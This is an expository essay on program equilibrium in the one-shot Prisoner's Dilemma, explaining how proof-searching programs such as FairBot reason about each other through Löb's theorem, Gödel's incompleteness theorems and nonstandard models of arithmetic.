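# Program equilibrium and the unprovable soundness of proof search

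## How can a program choose its move by searching for proofs about its opponent?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of picking an action. Each program reads the text of the other player's program and then picks an action for its own player. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Program games attract attention mainly because they make cooperation possible in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players should defect under standard analysis.

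Some programs in this literature search for a formal proof that the opponent will cooperate, and they cooperate only if they find one. If the opponent runs the same kind of search, the proof has to be about a proof search, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

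| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) uses these payoffs and lists three arguments for D. First, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing alone. Second, D guarantees at least 1, while C might yield 0. Third, D yields one unit more than C whatever the other player does, which Howard considers the most powerful argument. If both players choose D, they get 1 each, but they would get 2 each if both chose C.

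Howard then replaced the players with programs. In his imaginary tournament, competitors cannot recognise opponents as individuals, but each receives its opponent's program as data. He credits the idea to K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. D still gives a higher payoff against any given move, but the opponent's move can now depend on the code it reads. A player who submits a different program may face a different move, so comparing payoffs within one column of the table is no longer enough to decide which program to submit.

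*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" and illustrates it with two programmers deciding whether to open some private disk space to public use. Let U₁(p₁, p₂) be player 1's expected payoff when the players submit programs p₁ and p₂. The pair is a program equilibrium if no other program p₁′ gives U₁(p₁′, p₂) > U₁(p₁, p₂), and likewise for player 2. A program equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Every program must also produce a move. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so its programs always halt, and for richer languages he requires each program to reach an action regardless of the other programs.

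### Cooperating only with copies

The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses a program that now goes by the name CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(X):
    if X = CliqueBot: return C
    else: return D
```

Here X is the opponent's source code, and the equality test compares the two texts character by character. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the test fails, CliqueBot defects, and that player gets at most 1. So neither player gains by switching. Preston McAfee described such a program in an unpublished 1984 paper, Howard found it independently, and Tennenholtz later built a general theory on it. In any game, programs of this type can support every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as the others cannot prevent that player from getting. In Howard's tournament with five copies of the program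 and five unconditional defectors, each copy earns 13 points and each defector earns 9.

CliqueBot needs access to its own text, but it can't store a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard's solution is to write the instructions twice, the second time inside quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the other text begins with the quoted passage and continues with that same passage in quotation marks. Any text that passes this check is identical to the original. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text a quine. Kleene's recursion theorem generalizes this by showing that, for any computable procedure that takes a program's code as input, there is a program that applies the procedure to its own code. So a definition such as "let A be a program that does the following with A's code" is legitimate.

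CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates with so few opponents. Howard pointed out that a player could insert extra spaces into the program, adjust the stored copy to match, and get a program that cooperates with its own copies and defects against the original. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* that Howard wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee's was a formula of recursion theory. Those two versions would defect against each other. A list of acceptable opponents would help a little, but the programmers would have to anticipate one another, and they, not the program, would decide before the game who deserves cooperation.

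### Why simulation does not finish

A more flexible program could run its opponent's code to find the opponent's move, then make the same move. But if programs A and B both work this way, neither ever returns a move, because A starts by running B, which starts by running A, and so on forever.

A time limit stops the computation but doesn't produce cooperation. Howard considered programs that simulate N steps of the opponent and defect if they have no answer by then. When two of them have the same N, each needs more than N steps to run its own simulation, so both time out and defect. A program with a much larger N can predict one with a smaller N, which Howard observed gives a hierarchy with no program at the top.

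Randomness can keep programs from simulating each other forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each level of the nested simulation has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating further. The simulation therefore ends with probability 1, and every level above the last copies its cooperation.

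The other solution is to use proof, since one can often establish what a program will do without running it. For example, a reader can see that a program whose only line is "return C" cooperates with every opponent, without testing it against any of them.

### FairBot

Three programs recur in what follows. Their definitions come from Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*:

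```
CooperateBot(X): return C

DefectBot(X): return D

FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C": return C
    else: return D
```

The expression X(FairBot) = C means that X cooperates when FairBot is its opponent, and PA is Peano Arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because there is a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. It defects against DefectBot, provided PA does not prove falsehoods. It also cooperates with a copy or rewritten version of itself, by a theorem of Martin Löb. Barasz and colleagues credit the result about self-cooperation to Vladimir Slepnev. An earlier program in Slepnev's draft *loebian cooperation version 2* searched instead for a proof that the two players would make the same move.

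Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with itself. CooperateBot is exploitable because it always cooperates. FairBot is unexploitable if PA proves only true sentences, since it cooperates only after finding a PA proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

As Oesterheld notes, FairBot in this form is not strictly a program. No algorithm decides, for every sentence, whether PA proves it, and a search for a proof that does not exist would run forever without reaching the "else" line. A runnable version has to stop at some maximum proof length, but the unlimited version is easier to reason about.

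### Turning programs and proofs into numbers

PA has a handful of axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, and it allows mathematical induction for every property that its language can express. A formal proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule of logic. The last sentence is the one proved. A computer can check a proof mechanically by comparing each line with the axioms and rules. It can also search for proofs mechanically. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give a Python program that goes through all strings of characters up to a chosen length and runs a proof checker on each.

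PA's sentences are about numbers, but FairBot needs a sentence about a program. Each program, sentence and proof is therefore given its own number, called its Gödel number, much as a computer file, which is a string of digits, can be read as one large number. Running a program then becomes a calculation on numbers, and PA can express facts about that calculation. As Critch and colleagues stress, this works for any programming language, so FairBot and its opponent can be written in different languages.

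Proof checking is also such a calculation. There is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p is the number of a PA proof of the sentence with number x. Putting "there is a p such that" in front of it gives the provability formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* writes as Prov(x). For a sentence φ, □φ abbreviates Prov applied to φ's number. So □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, and it is true exactly when PA has a proof of φ.

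### Agents as formulas

In one of their two treatments of agents, Barasz and colleagues define an agent as an algorithm that receives its opponent's code and outputs C or D. This is concrete, but proofs about algorithms that call on each other become messy because they depend on delicate bounds on the lengths of other proofs.

An agent can also be a formula of arithmetic with one free variable. Put the Gödel number of Y into the formula X, and the result is a sentence, X(Y). If that sentence is true, X cooperates with Y; if its negation is true, X defects. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that this leaves no program out, since every program has a formula that represents it. Self-reference carries over as well. The diagonal lemma, the counterpart of Kleene's theorem for formulas, supplies a formula FairBot for which PA proves

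FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot).

The left side of the equivalence means that FairBot cooperates with X, and the right side means that PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. The equivalence does not involve search order, running time or halting. It is a statement about □, so logicians' general theorems about provability apply to it directly.

The drawback is that a formula cannot be run, and for some formulas PA cannot even prove which action they take. Barasz and colleagues answer that all their results have versions for programs with a suitable limit on proof length. Critch and colleagues regard this claim as promising but not yet established for every agent of this type.

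### Truth, proof, and proof of provability

Let φ be the sentence "CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot". Three different claims involve φ.

*φ is true* is a claim about CooperateBot's behaviour, which anyone can confirm by running CooperateBot on FairBot's code and seeing it return C.

"PA proves φ" means that there is a finite list of sentences that starts from PA's axioms and ends with φ. Another way to say this is that □φ is true. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot exactly when PA proves φ.

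*PA proves that PA proves φ.* Here the last sentence of the proof is □φ. By the equivalence for FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so a third program that searched for a PA proof of FairBot's move would find one.

All three claims hold in this example, and one link between them holds for every sentence. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the first of Löb's conditions on the provability formula. To see why it holds, let p be the Gödel number of a proof of φ. Checking that p codes a proof of φ is a finite calculation, and PA can reproduce any finite calculation. PA therefore proves that such a number exists, which is □φ.

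A true sentence does not always have a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states the first theorem as saying that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some sentence neither proved nor disproved. Either that sentence or its negation is true, so some truth has no proof in the system. Whether a sentence that has a proof is true depends on the quality of the system.

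### Sound and consistent theories

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only true sentences. Every sound theory is consistent, because contradictions are false, but a consistent theory can still prove false sentences.

To see this, let ⊥ be a fixed false sentence such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥, also written Con(PA), then states that PA is consistent. Assume that it is. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem then implies that PA does not prove Con(PA). Let T be the theory obtained by adding ¬Con(PA) to PA as an axiom. If T proved a contradiction, PA would prove the negation of the new axiom, which is equivalent to Con(PA). PA cannot prove this, so T is consistent. But T is not sound, because its new axiom is false.

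The difference can make a player lose the game. Suppose a FairBot searches T instead of PA, and its opponent cooperates exactly when PA proves 0 = 1. PA does not prove 0 = 1, so the opponent always defects. But T has an axiom stating that PA proves a contradiction, so T proves that the opponent cooperates. The FairBot therefore cooperates and gets 0, even though T is consistent.

This trick works only if the opponent's move depends on an unlimited search. If an ordinary program halts and returns D, T can prove that its move is D with a proof that follows the computation step by step. If T is consistent, it cannot also prove that the move is C. Consistency is therefore enough to protect FairBot against opponents that halt.

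### Inside and outside the theory

The argument that FairBot is unexploitable assumes that PA is sound. Mathematicians have good reason to believe this, because PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers and the rules of logic preserve truth. But that reasoning takes place in ordinary mathematics, outside PA. FairBot's search can use only PA's axioms, and the soundness of PA is not one of them.

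The gap matters even against the simplest uncooperative opponent, DefectBot, which always defects. PA is sound, so it has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot therefore defects against it. We can show this in a few lines of ordinary mathematics. A program that has to predict FairBot's move by finding a proof in PA has a harder task, because it must show that FairBot's search fails without assuming that PA proves only truths. FairBot faces a similar task whenever its opponent also decides by searching for proofs. What can a program prove about a proof search, whether its opponent's or its own?

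## Why can a theory not prove that whatever it proves is true?

Suppose program A has worked out that its opponent's search will find a PA proof of some sentence φ. A mathematician who regards PA as sound would conclude φ. To take the same step, a program that draws its conclusions from proofs in PA needs the sentence □φ → φ, which means that if PA proves φ, then φ. Logicians call this step reflection.

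A often doesn't need a theorem about reflection. If A has the text of a PA proof of φ, it can check every line and then has its own proof. If A has only a proof of □φ, it can search for a proof of φ. The search will succeed because PA is sound, so □φ is true. FairBot doesn't need such a theorem to act either, since its code plays C when it finds a proof of cooperation.

The difficulty arises when a program reasons about a search whose result is not yet known. A typical argument begins "Suppose the opponent's search finds a proof that A cooperates" and continues "Then A cooperates". There is no proof to check, and there may never be one, so the second sentence follows from the first only by reflection.

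PA cannot express in a single sentence that everything it proves is true. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula True(x) of arithmetic holds of exactly the Gödel numbers of the true sentences. If there were such a formula, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true", and L would be true exactly when it was not. However, PA can express □φ → φ separately for each sentence φ, so the question is which of these sentences it proves.

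### Three conditions on provability

The answer depends on three facts about □. Write PA ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ". For all sentences φ and ψ:

1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb formulated these conditions by modifying more complicated ones that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays introduced in 1939.

Condition 1 is that when PA proves a sentence, PA also proves that the sentence is provable in PA. This condition also appeared in the discussion of CooperateBot.

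Condition 2 means that PA can formalize joining proofs together. If we write a proof of φ after a proof of φ → ψ and add ψ as a last line, we get a proof of ψ. This is a simple calculation on Gödel numbers, and PA proves that it always works.

Condition 3 is the statement that if PA proves φ, then PA proves that PA proves φ. It resembles condition 1, but condition 1 applies only when PA actually has a proof of φ. Condition 3 is a theorem of PA for every φ, including sentences that have no proof, so a program can use it while merely supposing that φ is provable.

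Condition 3 holds because □φ states that some number passes a finite check. Logicians call sentences of this form Σ₁. "This program halts and returns C" is another example, because it states that a finite record of such a computation exists. *Back to Basics* (Smith, 2009) gives the theorem that even Robinson Arithmetic, which lacks PA's induction axioms, proves every true Σ₁ sentence. PA can carry out the argument for this theorem, applied to PA's own proofs, so PA ⊢ σ → □σ for every Σ₁ sentence σ. Condition 3 is the case where σ is □φ.

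Conditions 1 and 2 together imply that if PA ⊢ φ → ψ, then PA ⊢ □φ → □ψ. None of the conditions lets us infer φ from □φ.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's first theorem uses a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence B equivalent to its own provability, so that PA ⊢ B ↔ □B, is provable. B is true if it is provable and false if it is not. Both possibilities seem coherent, and nothing in B's construction appears to favour either.

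Löb answered the question three years later with a general theorem:

**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

For Henkin's sentence B, PA proves □B → B because this is one direction of the equivalence that defines B. So PA proves B, and B is true.

By the theorem, PA proves φ whenever it proves □φ → φ. This is surprising because □φ → φ seems so weak. It appears to state only that PA is reliable about φ, and it doesn't state that φ is true or provable in PA.

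To prove the theorem, assume PA ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence Ψ for which

PA ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ).

So Ψ is equivalent to the claim that if PA proves Ψ, then φ. Each line below is a theorem of PA.

| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ → (□Ψ → φ) | definition of Ψ, left to right |
| 2 | □Ψ → □(□Ψ → φ) | line 1, conditions 1 and 2 |
| 3 | □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □φ) | line 2, condition 2 |
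| 4 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | condition 3 |
| 5 | □Ψ → □φ | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 7 | □Ψ → φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Ψ | line 7 and the definition of Ψ, right to left |
| 9 | □Ψ | line 8, condition 1 |
| 10 | φ | lines 7 and 9 |

Lines 1 to 5 hold for any φ. They show that a proof of Ψ could be extended to a proof of φ, because it would yield □Ψ → φ by the definition of Ψ and □Ψ by condition 1, and these together imply φ. The assumption is used only at line 6, where it allows the step from "φ is provable" to "φ". Line 7 is then the right-hand side of the definition of Ψ, so PA proves Ψ and therefore also proves φ.

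The argument resembles Curry's paradox, which concerns the sentence "if this sentence is true, then φ". If the argument used truth instead of provability, line 6 would be "if φ is true, then φ", which is obviously true, and the ten lines would prove any φ, including 0 = 1. Provability avoids the paradox because the original line 6 is not available for every φ.

Barasz and colleagues state the theorem for any formal system that includes PA, with □ meaning provability in that system. A stronger theory may therefore prove new theorems about PA, but the same restriction applies to what it can prove about its own proofs.

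### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

When φ is the false sentence ⊥, the reflection sentence becomes □⊥ → ⊥. An implication with a false conclusion is equivalent to the negation of its premise, so this is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(PA). By Löb's theorem, if PA ⊢ Con(PA), then PA ⊢ ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's, provided that Gödel's theorem covers both PA and its extensions. Assume again that PA ⊢ □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, meaning that PA has no proof of φ. But PA has a proof of φ exactly when adding ¬φ leads to a contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding ¬φ to PA gives a contradiction, PA proves φ.

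To prove that if φ is provable in PA, then φ is true, PA must rule out the case in which φ is provable but false. This means proving that if φ is false, then PA + ¬φ is consistent. PA + ¬φ would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids unless PA + ¬φ is inconsistent.

Neither theorem is a reason to doubt PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Gödel's theorems notes that the second theorem concerns derivability inside a formal system, and that an ordinary mathematical argument could still establish consistency conclusively. For example, standard set theory proves that PA is consistent.

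### Where reflection is available

The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial. If PA proves φ, then it proves "if anything at all, then φ", and □φ → φ is a sentence of this kind. So the boundary is exact:

PA ⊢ □φ → φ if and only if PA ⊢ φ.

Four choices of φ show what falls on each side of it, assuming that PA is sound:

| φ | Is φ true? | Does PA prove φ? | Does PA prove □φ → φ? |
|---|---|---|---|
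| CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 = 1 | no | no | no |
| Con(PA) | yes | no | no |
| ¬Con(PA) | no | no | no |

All four reflection sentences are true, because a sound theory never proves a falsehood. PA proves only the one about CooperateBot, which is of no use because a program could get φ directly from the proof of φ.

For 0 = 1, the reflection sentence is Con(PA). The same holds for every sentence that PA refutes, because a proof of such a sentence would give PA a contradiction. For φ = Con(PA), the reflection sentence is true because its conclusion is true, but PA does not prove it. For φ = ¬Con(PA), the reflection sentence means that if PA proves its own inconsistency, then PA is inconsistent. A consistent theory can prove its own inconsistency, as PA+¬Con(PA) does, so this implication is not a truism, although it is easy to mistake for one.

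So a program cannot use reflection to prove anything new. It can use the step "if the opponent's search proves φ, then φ" only when it could have proved φ without mentioning the opponent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff encountered the same gap in 2013 while studying agents that build successors. Their agent takes an action only after proving, in some theory T, that the action meets a criterion such as safety. Before building a successor that follows the same rule, the agent has to conclude that any action b the successor takes will be safe. It knows that the successor will take b only if T proves that b is safe. The successor's proofs do not exist yet, so the agent cannot check them individually. It needs the general step from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe", which is reflection for T. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe Löb's theorem as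 a serious obstacle to this work. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch positive results for agents that maximize expected utility.

### What FairBot's safety assumes

FairBot's defining equivalence is FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot). The claim that X does not exploit FairBot is

FairBot(X) → X(FairBot).

Replace the left side by its equivalent, and the claim becomes

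□X(FairBot) → X(FairBot).

Reflection for the sentence X(FairBot) is the claim that if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then X does cooperate. PA can prove that this claim is equivalent to FairBot being safe against X, because FairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves that X does not exploit FairBot exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. These are also exactly the cases in which FairBot cooperates with X. So if FairBot defects against an opponent, PA cannot prove that the opponent does not exploit FairBot. This includes DefectBot, which always defects.

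The outside argument for FairBot's safety avoids this limit because it assumes that PA is sound. Barasz and colleagues state that assumption, and LaVictoire and colleagues also require trust in the formal system FairBot uses. The argument gives FairBot's programmer good reason to submit the program, but an opponent that searches for a PA proof that FairBot is safe will not find one.

That could matter in a game where a program cooperates with Y only after proving in PA that Y cooperates with it and that no program exploits Y. The program would never cooperate with FairBot, because PA does not prove FairBot unexploitable. One of the open problems in the paper by Barasz and colleagues concerns a similar program, which cooperates if some formal system proves that Y cooperates with it and that Y is unexploitable, "given the consistency of some other formal system". The proviso assumes consistency,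 which the second incompleteness theorem prevents a consistent system such as PA from proving about itself. This raises the question of how much of FairBot's safety one can recover by assuming only consistency.

### Consistency is enough against programs that halt

Consistency is enough to protect FairBot against opponents that halt. If X halts on FairBot's code and returns D, the sentence stating this is a true Σ₁ sentence. By a theorem that Smith gives, every theory that contains Robinson Arithmetic, a weak theory of arithmetic, proves all such sentences. If the theory is consistent, it cannot also prove that X returns C.

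The protection covers CliqueBot and every program that stops searching after a fixed number of steps, but not opponents that may search forever.

PA can reproduce most of this reasoning internally:

- Suppose X halts on FairBot's code and returns D. This supposition is a Σ₁ sentence, so PA proves that it implies its own provability.
- Suppose also that FairBot cooperates with X. By FairBot's definition, PA then has a proof that X returns C.
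- PA proves that no program returns two different results on the same input. By condition 2, the two proofs combine into a proof of ⊥.

Hence PA proves that *if* PA is consistent, no program that halts and returns D exploits FairBot. PA can state this as a single sentence about all programs, despite Tarski's theorem, because arithmetic can define "halts and returns D", though not truth in general.

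The remaining premise is Con(PA). PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom proves FairBot safe against every program that halts. PA alone does not, because that would include proving FairBot safe against DefectBot.

### Arbitrary formulas require soundness

When players may submit any formula of arithmetic with one free variable, the consistency of the theory FairBot searches is no longer enough to prevent exploitation. Let T be a theory that contains PA, and let FairBot_T be the FairBot that searches for proofs in T instead of PA. No formula exploits FairBot_T if and only if every sentence of arithmetic that T proves is true.

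One direction repeats the outside argument for PA. For the other, suppose T proves some false sentence σ. Let X(x) be the formula "σ and x = x", where "x = x" is always true and serves only to supply a free variable. Against every opponent, X cooperates if σ is true and defects if σ is false. Since T proves σ, it proves that X cooperates with FairBot_T, so FairBot_T cooperates. But X defects, because σ is false.

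Every false theorem of T thus lets some formula exploit FairBot_T. The soundness of T is both necessary and sufficient to prevent every such exploitation.

Ordinary programs that might run forever lie in between. If such a program never returns a move, the sentence "it halts and returns C" is false, so the program defects in the formula version of the game. FairBot_T then needs T to prove no false sentence of the form "this program halts and returns C". Full soundness guarantees this, but the weaker condition of ω-consistency is enough. Smith calls a theory ω-inconsistent if, for some property, it proves that some number has the property and also proves, of each particular number, that it lacks the property. Such a theory cannot be true of the natural numbers, although it may be free of contradictions.

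If T is ω-consistent, then any program that T proves halts and returns C really does so. Suppose T proves this of a program that does not. T then proves that some number records a computation of the program ending in C. But no number does, and T proves this for each particular number by a finite calculation. So T is ω-inconsistent.

### A FairBot that searches an unsound theory

An opponent can exploit a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+¬Con(PA) because that theory is consistent but not ω-consistent. Barasz and colleagues mention such a FairBot, but only to show that it reaches mutual cooperation with a FairBot that searches PA+Con(PA). The exploitation follows from the definitions and is not taken from their paper.

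Let T now be PA+¬Con(PA). The opponent X that cooperates exactly when PA proves 0 = 1 can take the form of a program that ignores the code it receives:

```
X(Y):
    for each PA proof p, in order of length:
        if p proves "0 = 1": return C
```

PA is consistent, so X never reaches the return instruction. As a formula, X satisfies X(Y) ↔ □⊥ for every Y, where □ still means provability in PA. The axiom ¬Con(PA) is equivalent to □⊥, so T proves X(FairBot_T). FairBot_T therefore cooperates with X, but X defects, so FairBot_T gets 0 and X gets 3. The original FairBot, which searches for proofs in PA, would defect against X and get 1, because PA does not prove □⊥.

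T proves, for each individual p, that p is not a PA proof of 0 = 1, so it correctly predicts any version of X that stops after N proofs and returns D, however large N is. Yet T also proves that a PA proof of 0 = 1 exists, and no finite computation contradicts that.

T's predictions about FairBot_T itself are equally unreliable. T contains all of PA's axioms, so T proves that any contradiction in PA is also a contradiction in T. Since T proves that PA is inconsistent, it proves that T is inconsistent too. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so T proves that T proves that Y cooperates with FairBot_T, for any opponent Y. By the definition of FairBot_T, T therefore proves that FairBot_T cooperates with every opponent. But FairBot_T actually defects against DefectBot, because T is consistent and proves that DefectBot defects. A program that relied on T to predict FairBot_T's move in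 that game would wrongly predict C.

Even a proof in T that FairBot_T is safe against X does not protect it. The claim that X does not exploit FairBot_T is □_T X(FairBot_T) → X(FairBot_T), where □_T means provability in T. T proves X(FairBot_T), so it also proves this implication, because any implication follows from its conclusion. But the implication is false, since X(FairBot_T) is provable in T and false. T therefore proves that FairBot_T is safe against X, even though X takes 3 and leaves it 0.

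## Why can a program not prove that a search for a false statement will fail?

DefectBot's code is the single instruction "return D". Let δ be the sentence "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot". PA proves ¬δ in a few lines, so if it also proved δ, it would prove a contradiction. PA is consistent, so it does not prove δ. FairBot's search therefore fails, FairBot defects, and both players get 1.

This argument assumes only that PA is consistent. A program that predicts FairBot's move by searching for PA proofs cannot use that assumption, and PA cannot prove the conclusion without it.

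### FairBot's move and the consistency of PA

PA can prove exactly how FairBot's move depends on consistency:

| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬δ | DefectBot's code |
| 2 | δ ↔ ⊥ | line 1 |
| 3 | □δ ↔ □⊥ | line 2, conditions 1 and 2 |
| 4 | FairBot(DefectBot) ↔ □δ | definition of FairBot |
| 5 | FairBot(DefectBot) ↔ □⊥ | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | ¬FairBot(DefectBot) ↔ Con(PA) | line 5, with both sides negated |

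Line 2 holds because PA refutes both δ and ⊥, and any two sentences that PA refutes are equivalent in PA. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to "PA is consistent" by line 6. PA does not prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second theorem, so it does not prove that FairBot defects. It doesn't prove that FairBot cooperates either, because it would then prove □⊥ by line 5, and PA is sound and □⊥ is false.

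PA proves ¬δ, so by condition 1 it also proves □¬δ, which means that PA has a proof that DefectBot defects. The step from □¬δ to ¬□δ, which means that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, requires the same missing premise that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves both ¬δ and δ.

Barasz and colleagues note, when defining DefectBot, that for any opponent X, PA does not prove that "DefectBot cooperates with X" is unprovable in PA. PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom Con(PA), does prove it. They call this distinction "essential", and their program PrudentBot relies on it when it checks how an opponent treats DefectBot.

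### PA proves no sentence unprovable

The same limit applies to every search through all the proofs of PA, whatever the search is for. Let φ be any sentence. A contradiction implies everything, so PA proves ⊥ → φ. By conditions 1 and 2, PA then proves

□⊥ → □φ,

and therefore also

¬□φ → ¬□⊥.

The right side of the last line is Con(PA). So if PA proved that φ is unprovable, it would prove its own consistency, which a consistent PA cannot do.

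Löb's theorem gives another proof of this result. Suppose PA proves ¬□φ. Then PA also proves □φ → φ, because an implication with a false premise is true. By Löb's theorem PA proves φ, and by condition 1 it proves □φ, which contradicts ¬□φ.

*Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable* (Boolos, 1994) states the result without symbols. Unless mathematics is "a lot of bunk", it cannot prove that any particular claim has no proof. In Boolos's example, mathematics can prove that two plus two is not five, but it can't prove that "two plus two is five" has no proof. By "proved" Boolos means proved with all of mathematics, on the assumption that a single formal theory can capture it. So having FairBot search for proofs in a stronger theory does not remove the limit. If FairBot searched for proofs in standard set theory, set theory could not prove that FairBot defects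 against DefectBot, unless set theory is inconsistent.

Boolos adds that we can prove this fact itself: if "two plus two is five" can be proved unprovable, then it can also be proved. For PA, the corresponding theorem is □Con(PA) → □⊥. Lines 5 and 6 of the table turn this into the theorem that if PA proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, then FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. This is not a paradox, because PA has no such proof. If it had one, PA would be inconsistent, and FairBot would find a proof of anything it searched for.

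PA therefore also never proves that FairBot defects, whoever the opponent is. FairBot defects against X exactly when PA has no proof that X cooperates with FairBot, and PA cannot prove any sentence to be unprovable in PA. Oesterheld makes the same observation about FairBot and two related programs that cooperate only after finding a proof. If PA were inconsistent, each program's test would succeed on every input, so a proof that one of them does not cooperate has to assume that PA is consistent.

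For some opponents, assuming that PA is consistent is still not enough to prove that the search will fail. Barasz and colleagues define TrollBot, which cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. Against FairBot, TrollBot therefore searches for a proof that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. That statement is equivalent to □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent, so TrollBot cooperates exactly when PA proves its own inconsistency (□□⊥). Because PA is sound, it does not prove this, and TrollBot defects.

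The sentence "TrollBot defects against FairBot" is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, which means that PA does not refute Con(PA), or equivalently that PA+1 is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA+1 cannot prove this, so the consistency of PA+1 has to be added as a further axiom. LaVictoire and colleagues note that for any two of the programs in their paper, adding finitely many such axioms is enough to determine how they play against each other.

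PA cannot prove that a search through all of its own proofs will fail, but it can prove that some other searches will. For example, it proves that a search for an odd number divisible by 2 will never succeed. It also proves that Robinson Arithmetic, a weaker theory without induction, is consistent. So if FairBot searched for proofs in Robinson Arithmetic instead of PA, PA could prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

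### A model in which FairBot cooperates with DefectBot

If PA does not prove that FairBot defects, PA's axioms must be compatible with FairBot cooperating. The theory PA+¬Con(PA) illustrates what that would look like. It is consistent, even though its extra axiom is false. Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his incompleteness theorems, implies that every consistent theory has a model. A model of arithmetic is a collection of objects, with operations called addition and multiplication, for which all the axioms hold.

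The ordinary natural numbers form the standard model of PA. They are not a model of PA+¬Con(PA), because PA is consistent. Every model of PA+¬Con(PA) is therefore nonstandard, meaning that it begins with a copy of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and also contains elements larger than all of these. Thoralf Skolem constructed the first nonstandard models of arithmetic in 1934.

Let M be a model of PA+¬Con(PA). Since ¬Con(PA) holds in M, M has an element c that satisfies the formula "c is the Gödel number of a PA proof of ⊥". This c is not an ordinary number, because for each ordinary number n, PA proves by a finite calculation that n is not the Gödel number of such a proof, and everything PA proves holds in M. So c is larger than every ordinary number, and would have infinitely many digits if written in decimal.

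Nobody could write down or check the "proof" that c encodes, because it is not a finite list of symbols. It counts as a proof in M only because c satisfies the formula Proof(p, x). An ordinary number satisfies that formula exactly when it encodes a real proof, but PA's axioms do not rule out other elements that satisfy it.

FairBot(DefectBot) holds in M by line 5 of the table, because □⊥ holds there. DefectBot defects in M, because PA proves that it does. So in M DefectBot exploits FairBot, and the reflection sentence □δ → δ is false. FairBot cooperates with every opponent in M, because □φ holds there for every φ.

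This is no reason to expect FairBot to cooperate with DefectBot in an actual game. Barasz and colleagues define cooperation as the truth of X(Y) in the standard model, so what happens in M does not affect the payoffs. FairBot searches real proofs, which are finite and have ordinary Gödel numbers. A search that tried the numbers in order would never reach c, because it would have to finish all the ordinary numbers first. A computer could not simulate M either. Stanley Tennenbaum showed in 1959 that no program can compute addition in a countable nonstandard model of PA, however one labels its elements with ordinary numbers.

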